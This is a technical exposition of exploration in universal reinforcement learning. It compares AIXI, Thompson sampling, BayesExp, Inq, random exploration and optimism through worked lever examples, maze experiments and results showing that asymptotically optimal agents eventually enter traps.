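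A subjectivist can treat the fear of traps in the same way. An agent that gives the trap odds of 2 to 1 believes that pulling the lever will lower its reward by 0.2 units per step on average. A rule that forces it to pull anyway overrides its judgement and, if the trap is real, sends it to hell. If the designers consider the trap unlikely, they should give the agent a prior that reflects this. On this view, the machine was never neutral, and a rational agent should refuse a gamble that looks bad. An operator could still correct mistaken beliefs by supplying the missing experience.

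This is a good defence of AIXI's decision rule, but a less convincing one of priors based on program length, because it assumes that the prior expresses someone's judgement about the lever. In the two-lever example, if the odds of the trap are 0.5, a pull is worth 0.6 and the agent pulls. Making the trap program one bit shorter doubles the odds, which lowers the value to 0.45, and the agent never pulls. Few people who choose a programming language have an opinion about the lever precise to one bit. The choice of language can therefore permanently determine the agent's behaviour without reflecting what anyone believes about the risk.

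Designers could set the odds by hand for the dangers they know about, but not for every action in every computable environment. A universal prior was meant to make this unnecessary.

### Better machines and short curricula

Whether some universal machines suit agents better than others is an open question. It is also unknown when a short sequence of early experiences, called a *curriculum*, can give an agent with one machine's prior nearly the same beliefs as an agent with another's.

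A one-step curriculum can be enough for the dogmatic prior, because a single forced departure from $\pi$ stops the dogma from influencing the agent's choices.

Other fears may concern many actions, and a curriculum cannot include them all. Suppose that there are ten levers in a training room and an eleventh where the agent will work. Each lever pays 0.9 if it is harmless, and the safe alternative pays 0.5. The agent considers three hypotheses:

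- All eleven levers are harmless (odds 1).
- Each lever independently has a one-half chance of being a trap (odds 10).
- Only the eleventh lever is a trap (odds 0.1).

The agent pulls no levers on its own, because it gives every lever at least a 45% chance of being a trap. Suppose a trainer makes it pull the ten levers in the training room, and all are harmless. This reduces the odds of the second hypothesis by a factor of 1,024. The probability the agent gives to the eleventh lever being a trap falls from 46% to about 9%, and it will pull that lever on its own.

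The lessons work by discrediting a general rule that also covered the eleventh lever. They don't lower the probability of the hypothesis that only the eleventh lever is a trap, because that hypothesis correctly predicts every lesson. If it started with odds of 2 to 1, the agent would finish training 67% confident that the lever is a trap. A short curriculum can help only if the machine already makes such exceptions improbable, and nobody has shown which machines do so for a wide range of actions.

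## Agents built to explore: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

A trainer can end a mistaken fear by making the agent pull the lever. The agent can also end it alone if its decision rule sometimes picks actions that are suboptimal under its beliefs, as Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq do. These rules use the same Bayesian mixture as AIXI and update it the same way, but choose actions differently. Their guarantees cover any countable class of environments in which the true environment has positive prior weight, so they hold even when the prior makes a trap very likely.

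### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his rule in 1933 for bandit problems. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first suggested it for general reinforcement learning in 2010, with a new draw at every step. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a variant that draws less often. Their agent uses a sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero, and it repeats two steps:

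1. Draw one environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the policy that is optimal in $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

If AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that a lever is a trap, it never pulls the lever, but a Thompson sampler with the same belief has a 40% chance of pulling it after the first draw.

The agent follows the hypothesis it has drawn for a whole horizon because some rewards appear only after a long run of unrewarded actions. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 1% predicts a reward after ten such actions. An agent that draws once per horizon has a 1% chance of carrying out the whole plan. If it drew again at every step, it would have to draw the same hypothesis ten times in a row, which has probability $10^{-20}$. Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for a whole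 effective horizon infinitely often, because a path of that length may start to yield rewards at any time.

Thompson sampling is provably asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's own value goes to zero. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a gap above any fixed positive size going to zero.

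The proof starts from on-policy convergence, by which the agent's forecasts for its own policy become accurate. That policy is a random mixture of the policies that are optimal in the environments it might draw. If an environment keeps a weight of at least 0.01, the agent has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing it twice in a row, which covers a full horizon from any starting point. So if two environments differ by at most $10^{-6}$ in their forecasts for the agent's own policy, they differ by at most 0.01 in their forecasts for the policy that is optimal in the drawn environment. In this way, the true environment $\mu$ and a typical draw $\rho$ come to agree about the optimal policies of both:

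$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu}.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The last term is the true value of the policy the agent is following, so that policy is nearly optimal.

Leike and colleagues show with an example that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2, and taking $\alpha$ twice in a row gives no reward unless a better state has opened up. In environment $\nu_k$ that state opens after step $k$, while in $\nu_\infty$ it never opens. An agent in $\nu_\infty$ can never rule out the environments in which the state opens later, so it occasionally samples one of them. After its first $\alpha$ it would do best to turn back, but it is committed to a second $\alpha$. Under geometric discounting, the gap between the optimal value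 and the agent's value at that moment is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, or about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$. These mistakes become rarer, but this lower bound applies to each of them, so the gap doesn't converge to zero with probability 1.

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even where there are no traps. In another of their examples, the first arm of a bandit gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm, while a Thompson sampler tries $n/2$ of the others on average before it finds the best one. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the Bayes-optimal agent loses half a unit of reward over 100 steps compared with always choosing the best arm, and the Thompson sampler loses about 50 units.

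### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines AIXI with the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA. In the form that Leike gives, the falling sequence $\varepsilon_t$ serves as a threshold for information. The agent works out the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and then does one of two things:

- If the gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
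- Otherwise it takes one action as AIXI would, and then checks again.

BayesExp never has to decide that it has finished exploring, because a later threshold may always be low enough to start another phase. Leike considers and rejects a plan that might seem simpler, in which the agent seeks information up to some fixed date and follows AIXI from then on. This would work with a suitable date, but to recognise that date the agent would have to compare its policy with the best one in the true environment, and it doesn't know what that environment is.

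Exploration still takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time, because there is only so much to learn. The information an agent expects to gain over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, for example, the limit is 10 bits. If the prior has an entropy of 20 bits, the agent expects fewer than 2,000 exploration phases that each start with an expected gain above 0.01 bits. If the true environment is one the agent considered unlikely, the expected number of phases can be higher, but by at most a factor of one over its prior weight, $1/w(\mu)$, which is finite. The argument fails if the prior has infinite entropy, which is possible with infinitely many hypotheses even though their weights add up to 1.

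Between exploration phases, no plan within the horizon is expected to yield more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information. The agent's forecasts are then nearly right for all such plans, including those it does not intend to follow, so AIXI's choice is nearly optimal.

According to Leike and colleagues, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Geometric discounting meets this condition. But with weights $\gamma_k = k^{-2}$, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so even rare exploration phases could take up most of the agent's life. The threshold must also fall slowly enough, since a lower threshold allows more exploration phases.

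### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Inq decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The amount it expects to learn doesn't have to pass a threshold.

Inq considers *expeditions*, which are plans for the next $m$ steps that may depend on what the agent sees on the way. For every length $m$ it finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. It also keeps track of expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago, so that it can continue one. At each step, the probability of taking the action prescribed by the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago is

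$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information gain that the agent expected from the expedition when it began, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. There are $m$ possible values of $k$ for each $m$, so the upper limits add up to $\sum_m \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = 1$. With the remaining probability, Inq acts as AIXI would.

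To complete a ten-step expedition, the agent must choose it at ten separate steps. The probability of choosing it at each step is at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing it this way from any given start is at most about $10^{-30}$, though expeditions of other lengths may prescribe some of the same actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would drop repeatedly throughout its life.

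Inq is provably strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, for any $\varepsilon$, some fixed number of upcoming steps holds all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.

The prior must also have finite entropy. The paper ensures this by giving each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an environment of complexity 100 bits gets a factor of $2^{-110}$ instead of $2^{-100}$.

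The proof has three steps:

1. Because the total information is finite, the probability of starting an expedition of any given length goes to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring.
2. That probability depends on the most informative expedition, so the information gain available from every plan of that length also goes to zero. The weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the agent's forecasts for all these plans become accurate.
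3. Only a bounded number of future steps matter. Accurate forecasts over those steps make AIXI's choice nearly optimal, and Inq now makes that choice almost all the time.

The paper describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the theorem it cites establishes optimality in mean. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal.

### The 2011 impossibility theorem

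In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Inq's class includes all of those environments. The two results are consistent because the earlier paper defines a policy as a function that gives one action for each history, while Inq chooses at random.

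The 2011 proof uses two actions. In environment $\mu$, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so an agent about to press "down" 29 times in a row has a value of at most about 0.37, compared with the optimal 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can start only finitely many such runs, so after some step $T$ it starts none. Environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ except that "down" pays 1 once the agent has pressed it 29 times in a row after $T$. The agent sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it never completes a run, and its value stays at most 0.5 when about 0.75 is available.

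A random policy may have no step $T$ after which it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores ever more rarely but still infinitely often. In $\mu$, Inq's value stays near 0.5 even when it has happened to press "down" 20 times in a row, since it will probably press "up" next. In $\nu$, the weight of the true environment never falls below its starting value, so Inq can always expect some information from a run of 29 presses. Once Inq has exhausted any expeditions that are more informative, the probability of this one stays above some positive number, so Inq eventually completes it.

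BayesExp makes no random choices, so the theorem applies to it, and weak optimality is the most it can achieve. Thompson sampling chooses at random but then acts on the same draw for a whole horizon, which causes the drop in value in the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ example. Leike and colleagues expect that a version that makes a new draw at every step could be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function.

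*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proves that no computable policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can predict the policy's action at each step and give reward 1 for any other action. It further proves that under the discount function $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. With this function, half the remaining discount weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so a thorough exploration phase may have to last as long as the agent has already run. Thompson sampling's in-mean guarantee still holds under this discount function.

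The paper constructs an incomputable agent that is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that still fits the evidence, and it explores in bursts.

Inq is also incomputable, and Cohen and colleagues note that the argument against computable policies applies to random ones too. They suspect Inq would lose strong optimality if its horizon kept growing, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent learns about distant consequences. More tentatively, they suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

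### The two levers with 99% belief in a trap

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the untried lever leads to hell, when in fact it pays 0.9. Pulling the safe lever never changes this belief, so AIXI never pulls the untried one.

A Thompson sampler has a 1% chance of drawing the harmless environment each time, so on average it first pulls the lever after its 100th draw. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t$ at about 0.01, each draw lasts 459 steps. The 99 unsuccessful draws therefore take about 45,000 steps, and the agent loses 0.4 units of reward on each step. The wait gets longer as $\varepsilon_t$ falls.

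For BayesExp, the expected information gain from a pull is 0.081 bits. It stays at that level as long as the agent avoids the lever, so any threshold that falls to zero eventually drops below it. If $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, this happens at step 154. The agent then starts a 251-step exploration phase, during which it pulls the lever.

When $\eta = 1$ and information is measured in bits, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a probability of at least 0.081 of pulling the lever at each step, so its first pull takes at most about 12 steps on average.

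Stronger fears take longer to overcome:

| Belief in the trap | Thompson sampling, average wait in steps | BayesExp, step at which exploration starts | Inq, upper limit on average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45,000 | 154 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 459,000 | 7,685 | 88 |
| 99.9999% | 459 million | 2.2 billion | 47,000 |

Each column depends on a free choice, so the table does not rank the agents. With $\eta = 0.0001$, Inq's upper limit in the first row would be about 124,000 steps, and a threshold that fell more slowly would delay BayesExp. In every case one pull is enough to correct the mistake, because a reward of 0.9 refutes the trap hypothesis. All three agents would pull the lever equally early if the trap were real.

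The rules would treat some third levers differently. Suppose that under every hypothesis a third lever is harmless and gives less reward than the safe one, but its reward is 0.1 under some hypotheses and 0.3 under others. Thompson sampling never tries this lever, because it is not the best choice in any environment the agent could draw. BayesExp and Inq eventually try it, because they can learn something from it. Leike and colleagues therefore call Thompson sampling's exploration more reward-oriented, and note that in some classes it never learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

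The same reasoning applies to the dogmatic prior. The environment $\nu$ that punishes any departure from $\pi$ keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ while the agent follows $\pi$, so a Thompson sampler takes about $1/\varepsilon$ draws on average to pick a different environment. If that environment's optimal policy departs from $\pi$, the agent departs too. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller can delay the departure for as long as the prior's designer likes, but a dogmatic prior can't hold a Thompson sampler to a bad policy forever, although it can do this to AIXI.

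### Random exploration

A much simpler rule, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, is to act as AIXI would but take a random action at a certain rate. In the two-lever example, half of the random actions would pull the untried lever, so at a rate of 1% the agent would pull it after 200 steps on average, however strong its fear.

An agent that explores at a fixed rate never stops exploring. If the second lever were harmless but gave no reward, the agent would keep losing 0.5 units at one step in 200. The gap would stay at 0.0025 forever, so the agent would fail every version of asymptotic optimality.

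If the rate falls as $1/t$, the agent still pulls a single lever infinitely often, but it may never carry out a longer experiment. With two actions, the chance that random choices ever produce a particular two-step sequence is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(\frac{1}{2t}\right)^2 \approx 0.41,$$

and for a ten-step sequence it is at most about 0.001. A rate that falls more slowly, such as $1/\log t$, would produce every finite sequence infinitely often.

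Even a slowly decaying exploration rate fails in some environments, because it doesn't depend on what there is to learn. Suppose a bell rings at ever rarer steps, spaced so that the exploration rate is below $2^{-k}$ by the $k$-th ring. Pulling the second lever during a ring would pay 1 for 100 steps instead of the safe lever's 0.5, but the agent is 99% sure that the second lever leads to hell. The chance that random exploration ever pulls that lever during a ring is at most 1/2. If it never does, the agent falls about 0.32 short of the optimal value at every ring, so it is not strongly optimal. Inq pulls the lever with probability at least 0.081 at every ring until it has tried it, because there is still information to gain.

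An agent can rely on random exploration more safely in a Markov decision process, since it may return to the same state and try something else. Cohen and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration suffices there, and contrast this with a chatbot's conversation, which never returns to an earlier state. In their 2020 paper, they identify environments that change over time as a key difficulty for $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration.

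### Optimism

An optimistic agent, as Sunehag and Hutter define it, ignores how probable the hypotheses are. It acts as if the true environment were the one with the highest optimal value among those the evidence hasn't ruled out. In the two-lever example, it pulls the untried lever at the first step even if it is 99.9999% sure of the trap, because the most it can get is 0.9 in the harmless environment and only 0.5 in the trapped one.

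Optimism works well in a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent either receives the reward expected in the chosen environment, which is at least as much as the best achievable in the true one, or sees a percept that rules out the chosen environment. In a class of ten environments, the agent can rule out at most nine. After the last one is ruled out, the agent is optimal, so optimism puts a finite limit on the number of mistakes, which the other three methods do not.

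A universal class removes that limit. For any history and any action, it contains an environment that fits the history and in which taking that action next leads to heaven. If the agent takes the action and doesn't reach heaven, another environment fits the new history and places heaven after the next action. An optimist that considered the whole class could keep acting on such environments forever, so it would need a rule for admitting hypotheses gradually. Leike lists optimism as another way to achieve asymptotic optimality, alongside BayesExp and Thompson sampling.

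### Experiments in grid mazes

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared Thompson sampling with an approximation of AIXI in their 2017 survey, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using the AIXIJS software. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10-by-10 maze. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only whether each neighbouring square is a wall. It loses 1 unit of reward for stepping on an empty square and 10 for bumping into a wall. A hidden dispenser gives 100 units with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The agents use a discount factor of 0.99 and simulate 600 futures for each decision, but they plan only six steps ahead, far less than their effective horizon. The results are averages over 50 runs.

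Thompson sampling earned less reward than the AIXI approximation, and its results varied more between runs. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. When the agent samples an environment where the dispenser is on a particular square, its best plan is to go there and wait, which is a slow way to search a maze. If that square is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planning horizon, so the planner can't produce a useful plan. The AIXI approximation keeps moving because each empty square it visits makes the others more likely to hold the dispenser.

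The gap narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds for each action. Thompson sampling plans in a single environment, so in the same time it can simulate more futures than an agent that plans in the whole mixture.

The AIXI approximation also effectively stopped exploring early, after about 150 steps in the 10-by-10 maze. In one 20-by-20 maze, it settled for a dispenser without finding a better one.

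The survey describes BayesExp but reports no test of it. Cohen and colleagues later ran BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq in the same software, with the same discount factor, six-step horizon and number of runs, and $\eta = 1$. In 10-by-10 mazes the three performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 mazes Inq matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling more often drew a dispenser beyond its planning horizon in the larger maze. Cohen and colleagues observe that exploring well in a grid maze just means visiting new squares.

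In both sets of experiments, the agents started with a uniform prior and the mazes contained no traps. The results therefore show how efficiently the agents search, but not whether they recover from a dogmatic prior or any other mistaken fear. The expeditions also lasted at most six steps, so the experiments could not test the exploration over whole effective horizons that the theorems require.

### How long recovery takes

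None of the theorems for the three agents bounds how long recovery takes. Leike and colleagues think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for classes this large. For any proposed bound, the class contains an environment in which the better action starts to yield reward only after that time. Until then, no agent can distinguish this environment from one in which the action never yields reward.

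The quantities in the proofs don't help much even for a single known fear. Cohen and colleagues show that if $q_t$ is Inq's probability of starting an $m$-step expedition at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^{\,m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior. Suppose that the prior has an entropy of 20 bits, that the true environment has a starting weight of one in a million, and that $\eta = 1$. For one-step expeditions the right-hand side is then 20 million. If a fear kept $q_t$ at 0.081, the bound would allow it to last for about 3 billion steps, although a pull with that probability comes within about 12 steps on average. The bound also depends on $w(\mu)$, which the agent can't know.

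Discounting further reduces the value of slow recovery. In the two-lever example with 99% belief in a spurious trap, a Thompson sampler has a value of about 0.504 at the first step, compared with 0.5 for AIXI and 0.9 for an agent that knows the lever is harmless. The Thompson sampler will almost certainly recover, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 45,000 steps away has almost no weight at the start. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the tension between using a criterion that concerns only the distant future and applying it to an agent that discounts that future.

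## What forced exploration costs when a trap is real

An agent with a forced exploration rule eventually pulls the untried lever, whatever it believes about the trap. The pull ends a mistake that was losing the agent reward if the lever is harmless, but it puts the agent in hell if the trap is real.

### Two worlds and one policy

The two-lever example has two possible worlds, a harmless world and a trap world. Suppose the agent sees the same percepts in both until the first pull. A policy then makes that pull at the same step in both worlds or, if it chooses at random, with the same probability at each step.

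Let $q$ be the expected discount factor at the moment of the first pull, so that

$$q = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\Gamma_T}{\Gamma_1}\right],$$

where $T$ is the step of the first pull and the ratio counts as 0 if the agent never pulls. An agent that pulls at once has $q = 1$, and one that never pulls has $q = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that uses the safe lever for 81 steps and then pulls has $q \approx 0.44$.

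In the harmless world the best possible value is 0.9. The agent earns 0.5 per step before the pull and at most 0.9 afterwards, so it loses at least $0.4(1-q)$. In the trap world the best possible value is 0.5, and the agent earns nothing from the pull onwards, so it loses $0.5q$. Pulling earlier reduces the loss in the harmless world and increases it in the trap world. The two amounts both equal $2/9$, or about 0.22, when $q = 4/9$.

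No policy can do better than this in both worlds. If we give the trap world a weight of 4/9 and the harmless world a weight of 5/9, the average loss is at least

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 0.5q + \tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 0.4(1-q) = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

for every $q$, so at least one of the two losses must be 2/9 or more. The weight of 4/9 is also the belief at which a Bayesian agent is indifferent between pulling and staying. An agent can achieve the bound by pulling at the first step with probability 4/9 and otherwise never pulling.

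Which of the decision rules discussed so far loses least depends on whether the trap is real. The table gives their losses for an agent that is 99% sure the trap is real, with the same settings as before. It assumes that BayesExp pulls at the start of its exploration phase, that Inq pulls with probability 0.081 per step, and that every agent stays with the better lever once it has found it.

| Decision rule | $q$ | Loss if the lever is harmless | Loss if the trap is real |
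|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| BayesExp | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Inq | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Optimism | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Discounting makes Thompson sampling look almost harmless in the trap world, because it pulls only after about 45,000 steps on average, when almost no discounted weight remains. If every step counts equally, the loss depends on the probability $P$ that the agent ever pulls. Over a long life, its average loss per step approaches at least $0.4(1-P)$ in the harmless world and $0.5P$ in the trap world. These are the same formulas with $P$ in place of $q$, so the bound of 2/9 also holds without discounting. A forced explorer has $P = 1$, so if the trap is real, it ends up losing 0.5 on every step, however slowly it explores.

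The bound depends on the rewards. It rises to 1/4 if the harmless lever leads to heaven, and to 1/2 in Hutter's pair of environments, where the agent must choose blindly between heaven and hell. In each case, a guarantee that assumes nothing about the environment has to hold in both worlds, so it cannot ensure a small loss.

### The Try Everything lemma

A universal class contains far more than two worlds, and Cohen and colleagues used the others to work out what an asymptotically optimal agent must do. They showed in their Try Everything lemma that if a context occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow any given computable deterministic policy from that context for $m$ consecutive steps, infinitely many times, however large $m$ is. A *context* here is a set of histories that a program can recognise, such as "the agent is standing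 at the edge of the cliff".

The lemma needs one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which the paper calls *No Heaven*. The agent's value must not approach 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The agent may receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as near-maximal rewards do not eventually fill most of its effective horizon. The assumption holds in the two-lever example because neither lever gives a reward above 0.9. The lemma could not apply to an agent that had reached heaven, because that agent could stop exploring without losing anything.

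The proof is simplest for a single action. Suppose the agent is in the trap world and never pulls the untried lever, so it earns 0.5 at every step. Let $\nu$ be an environment that matches the trap world until the first pull and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts in $\nu$, so it never pulls there either and keeps earning 0.5. Pulling would give it a value of 1 at any time, so its value in $\nu$ is always 0.5 below the optimum. But $\nu$ is computable, and a strongly optimal agent must succeed in every computable environment, so it must pull the lever in $\nu$. Because the two worlds are identical until the first pull, it must also pull the lever in the trap world.

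The same argument applies to later attempts. If the agent stopped after trying an action $n-1$ times, it would fail in the environment where the $n$-th attempt leads to heaven. The attempts may become ever rarer, as Inq's do, but the probability that they stop altogether is zero, no matter how many have failed.

For plans of several steps, the proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often. Each time, in some computable environment that fits its history, the last step leads to heaven. If the agent turned back every time from some point on, it would have a gap in that environment infinitely often. It must therefore complete all $m$ steps infinitely often.

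This proof does not use the agent's beliefs. An agent that is 99.9999% sure of a trap must still enter it, as must one that has never considered the danger, and a better universal Turing machine changes only how long the agent waits. The lemma does depend on the class of environments. If the agent considers only the harmless world and the trap world, another attempt leads to heaven in neither, and the proof fails.

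A weakly optimal agent has slightly more freedom, because only its average gap must go to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove the lemma for such agents only in contexts that occur *regularly*, meaning that the share of the agent's time spent in them does not shrink to zero.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

If an agent tries everything, and something it can try would destroy it, it will eventually be destroyed. To make this precise, the paper defines an event as *accessible infinitely often* if there are a recognisable context, a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that:

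- the context occurs infinitely often, and
- each time it occurs, following the policy for the next $k$ steps would bring about the event with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

By Theorem 1, if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or *becomes inaccessible*.

The proof adds one step to the lemma. If the event stays accessible, the agent follows the relevant policy for $k$ steps infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after $N$ non-overlapping runs of this kind is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. For example, if the agent has a 5% chance of falling each time it tries to balance at the cliff edge, its chance of surviving 20 attempts is about 36%, and its chance of surviving 100 is about 0.6%.

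Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent *incapacitated*. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot in the real world would have to lose much of their ordinary ability before they could no longer destroy themselves. They point out that even a pen gives people the means to do so, as mental hospitals know.

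The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. If it were defined as "all future rewards are 0", that event might become inaccessible for some obscure reason unrelated to incapacity. The definition might also count an agent as destroyed when a copy of it continues on another machine. The theorem covers any event that has a formal description. For sceptical readers, the paper offers the set of histories for which a particular person at a terminal, asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would answer yes with probability above 0.9. The event need not concern the agent. If the agent repeatedly has a recognisable chance of at least 1% of burning down the laboratory, the theorem implies that it will do so.

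"Inaccessible" is a weaker term than it sounds. Suppose that a machine kills its user with probability 1/4 on the first use, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. An agent that uses it forever survives with probability

$$\prod_{i=2}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.58 .$$

Each use of the machine carries some risk, but no fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ is below all the risks. If the machine is the only danger, destruction therefore counts as inaccessible, and the agent can survive without being incapacitated in any ordinary sense. It can also survive a danger that arises only a few times and then disappears. Neither exception applies to the two-lever example if the untried lever remains available, because every pull of that lever leads to hell with probability 1.

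Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for weakly optimal agents. Under it, every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. Suppose the agent can reach the cliff only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A strongly optimal agent must eventually jump, but Theorem 2 does not imply that a weakly optimal agent must, because those steps make up a vanishing share of its time. If the cliff is always nearby, both agents eventually jump.

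According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything lemma even when a heaven is accessible, so the negative results apply to them without the No Heaven assumption. They also ran the three agents in 10-by-10 mazes with real traps. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap took away 30 units of reward at every later step, while a dispenser gave 1 unit with probability 0.75. The agents initially considered an empty square, a wall, a dispenser and a trap equally likely at each position. Over 20 runs, the agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment shows that the danger can arise well within a simulation and not only in the limit. But it did not include a plain approximation of AIXI, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the exploration rules and how much a reward-maximiser planning six steps ahead would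 also have suffered.

### A criterion that a trapped agent satisfies

Asymptotic optimality ignores past losses, so an agent in hell has a gap of zero, and the criterion favours pulling the lever in the two-world example:

| Agent's choice | World | Reward per step | Gap from the current position | Loss per step compared with the best policy from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Harmless | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
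| Always stay | Trap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull, then choose the better lever | Harmless | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull, then choose the better lever | Trap | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the trap world, the criterion gives the same score to an agent that earns a reward of 0 forever as to one that earns 0.5 forever. It therefore penalises too much caution but never too little.

The last column of the table corresponds to *regret*, the total reward the best policy would have collected from the start minus the agent's own total. A common goal in reinforcement learning is sublinear regret, meaning the average regret per step goes to zero. This goal is much stricter, because an agent that enters a trap can never meet it if a better course was available. The bound of 2/9 means that no policy can achieve sublinear regret in both worlds of the two-world example.

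Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic Markov decision processes fall into traps if traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. Past mistakes don't count against an agent under it, but an agent that meets it is still certain to fall into a trap if one exists. The weaker goal doesn't allow more caution because it drops only the requirement to avoid permanent losses and keeps the requirement to find every permanent gain.

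Leike and Hutter wrote that adding an exploration component, or optimism, can alleviate AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal. These usual remedies do help by that standard. But if the fear was justified, they replace a permanent reward of 0.5 with a permanent reward of 0, and asymptotic optimality does not count this as a loss.

### Whether a cautious agent is behaving reasonably

Given what happens to agents that never stop exploring, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. The obvious objection is that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior makes the same decision wrongly. It prints the same sentence forever because its badly chosen prior makes exploration look too risky.

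This disagreement came up in a discussion of the dogmatic prior on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. One participant described two unsatisfactory agents. A universal explorer would work out everything if it survived, but it would almost certainly kill itself. An AIXI with a bad prior would survive for a long time but misunderstand the world. He suggested that, ideally, there would be a way to establish the minimum exploration rate an agent needs.

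Another participant replied that no such rate could be independent of the prior. Suppose two theories of physics, P1 and P2, both fit every observation so far. An experiment would distinguish between them, but it would destroy the universe if P1 were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable P1 is, which no observation so far can settle. An agent with the correct prior would explore the right amount without a minimum rate, while an agent with a bad prior might explore too much as easily as too little.

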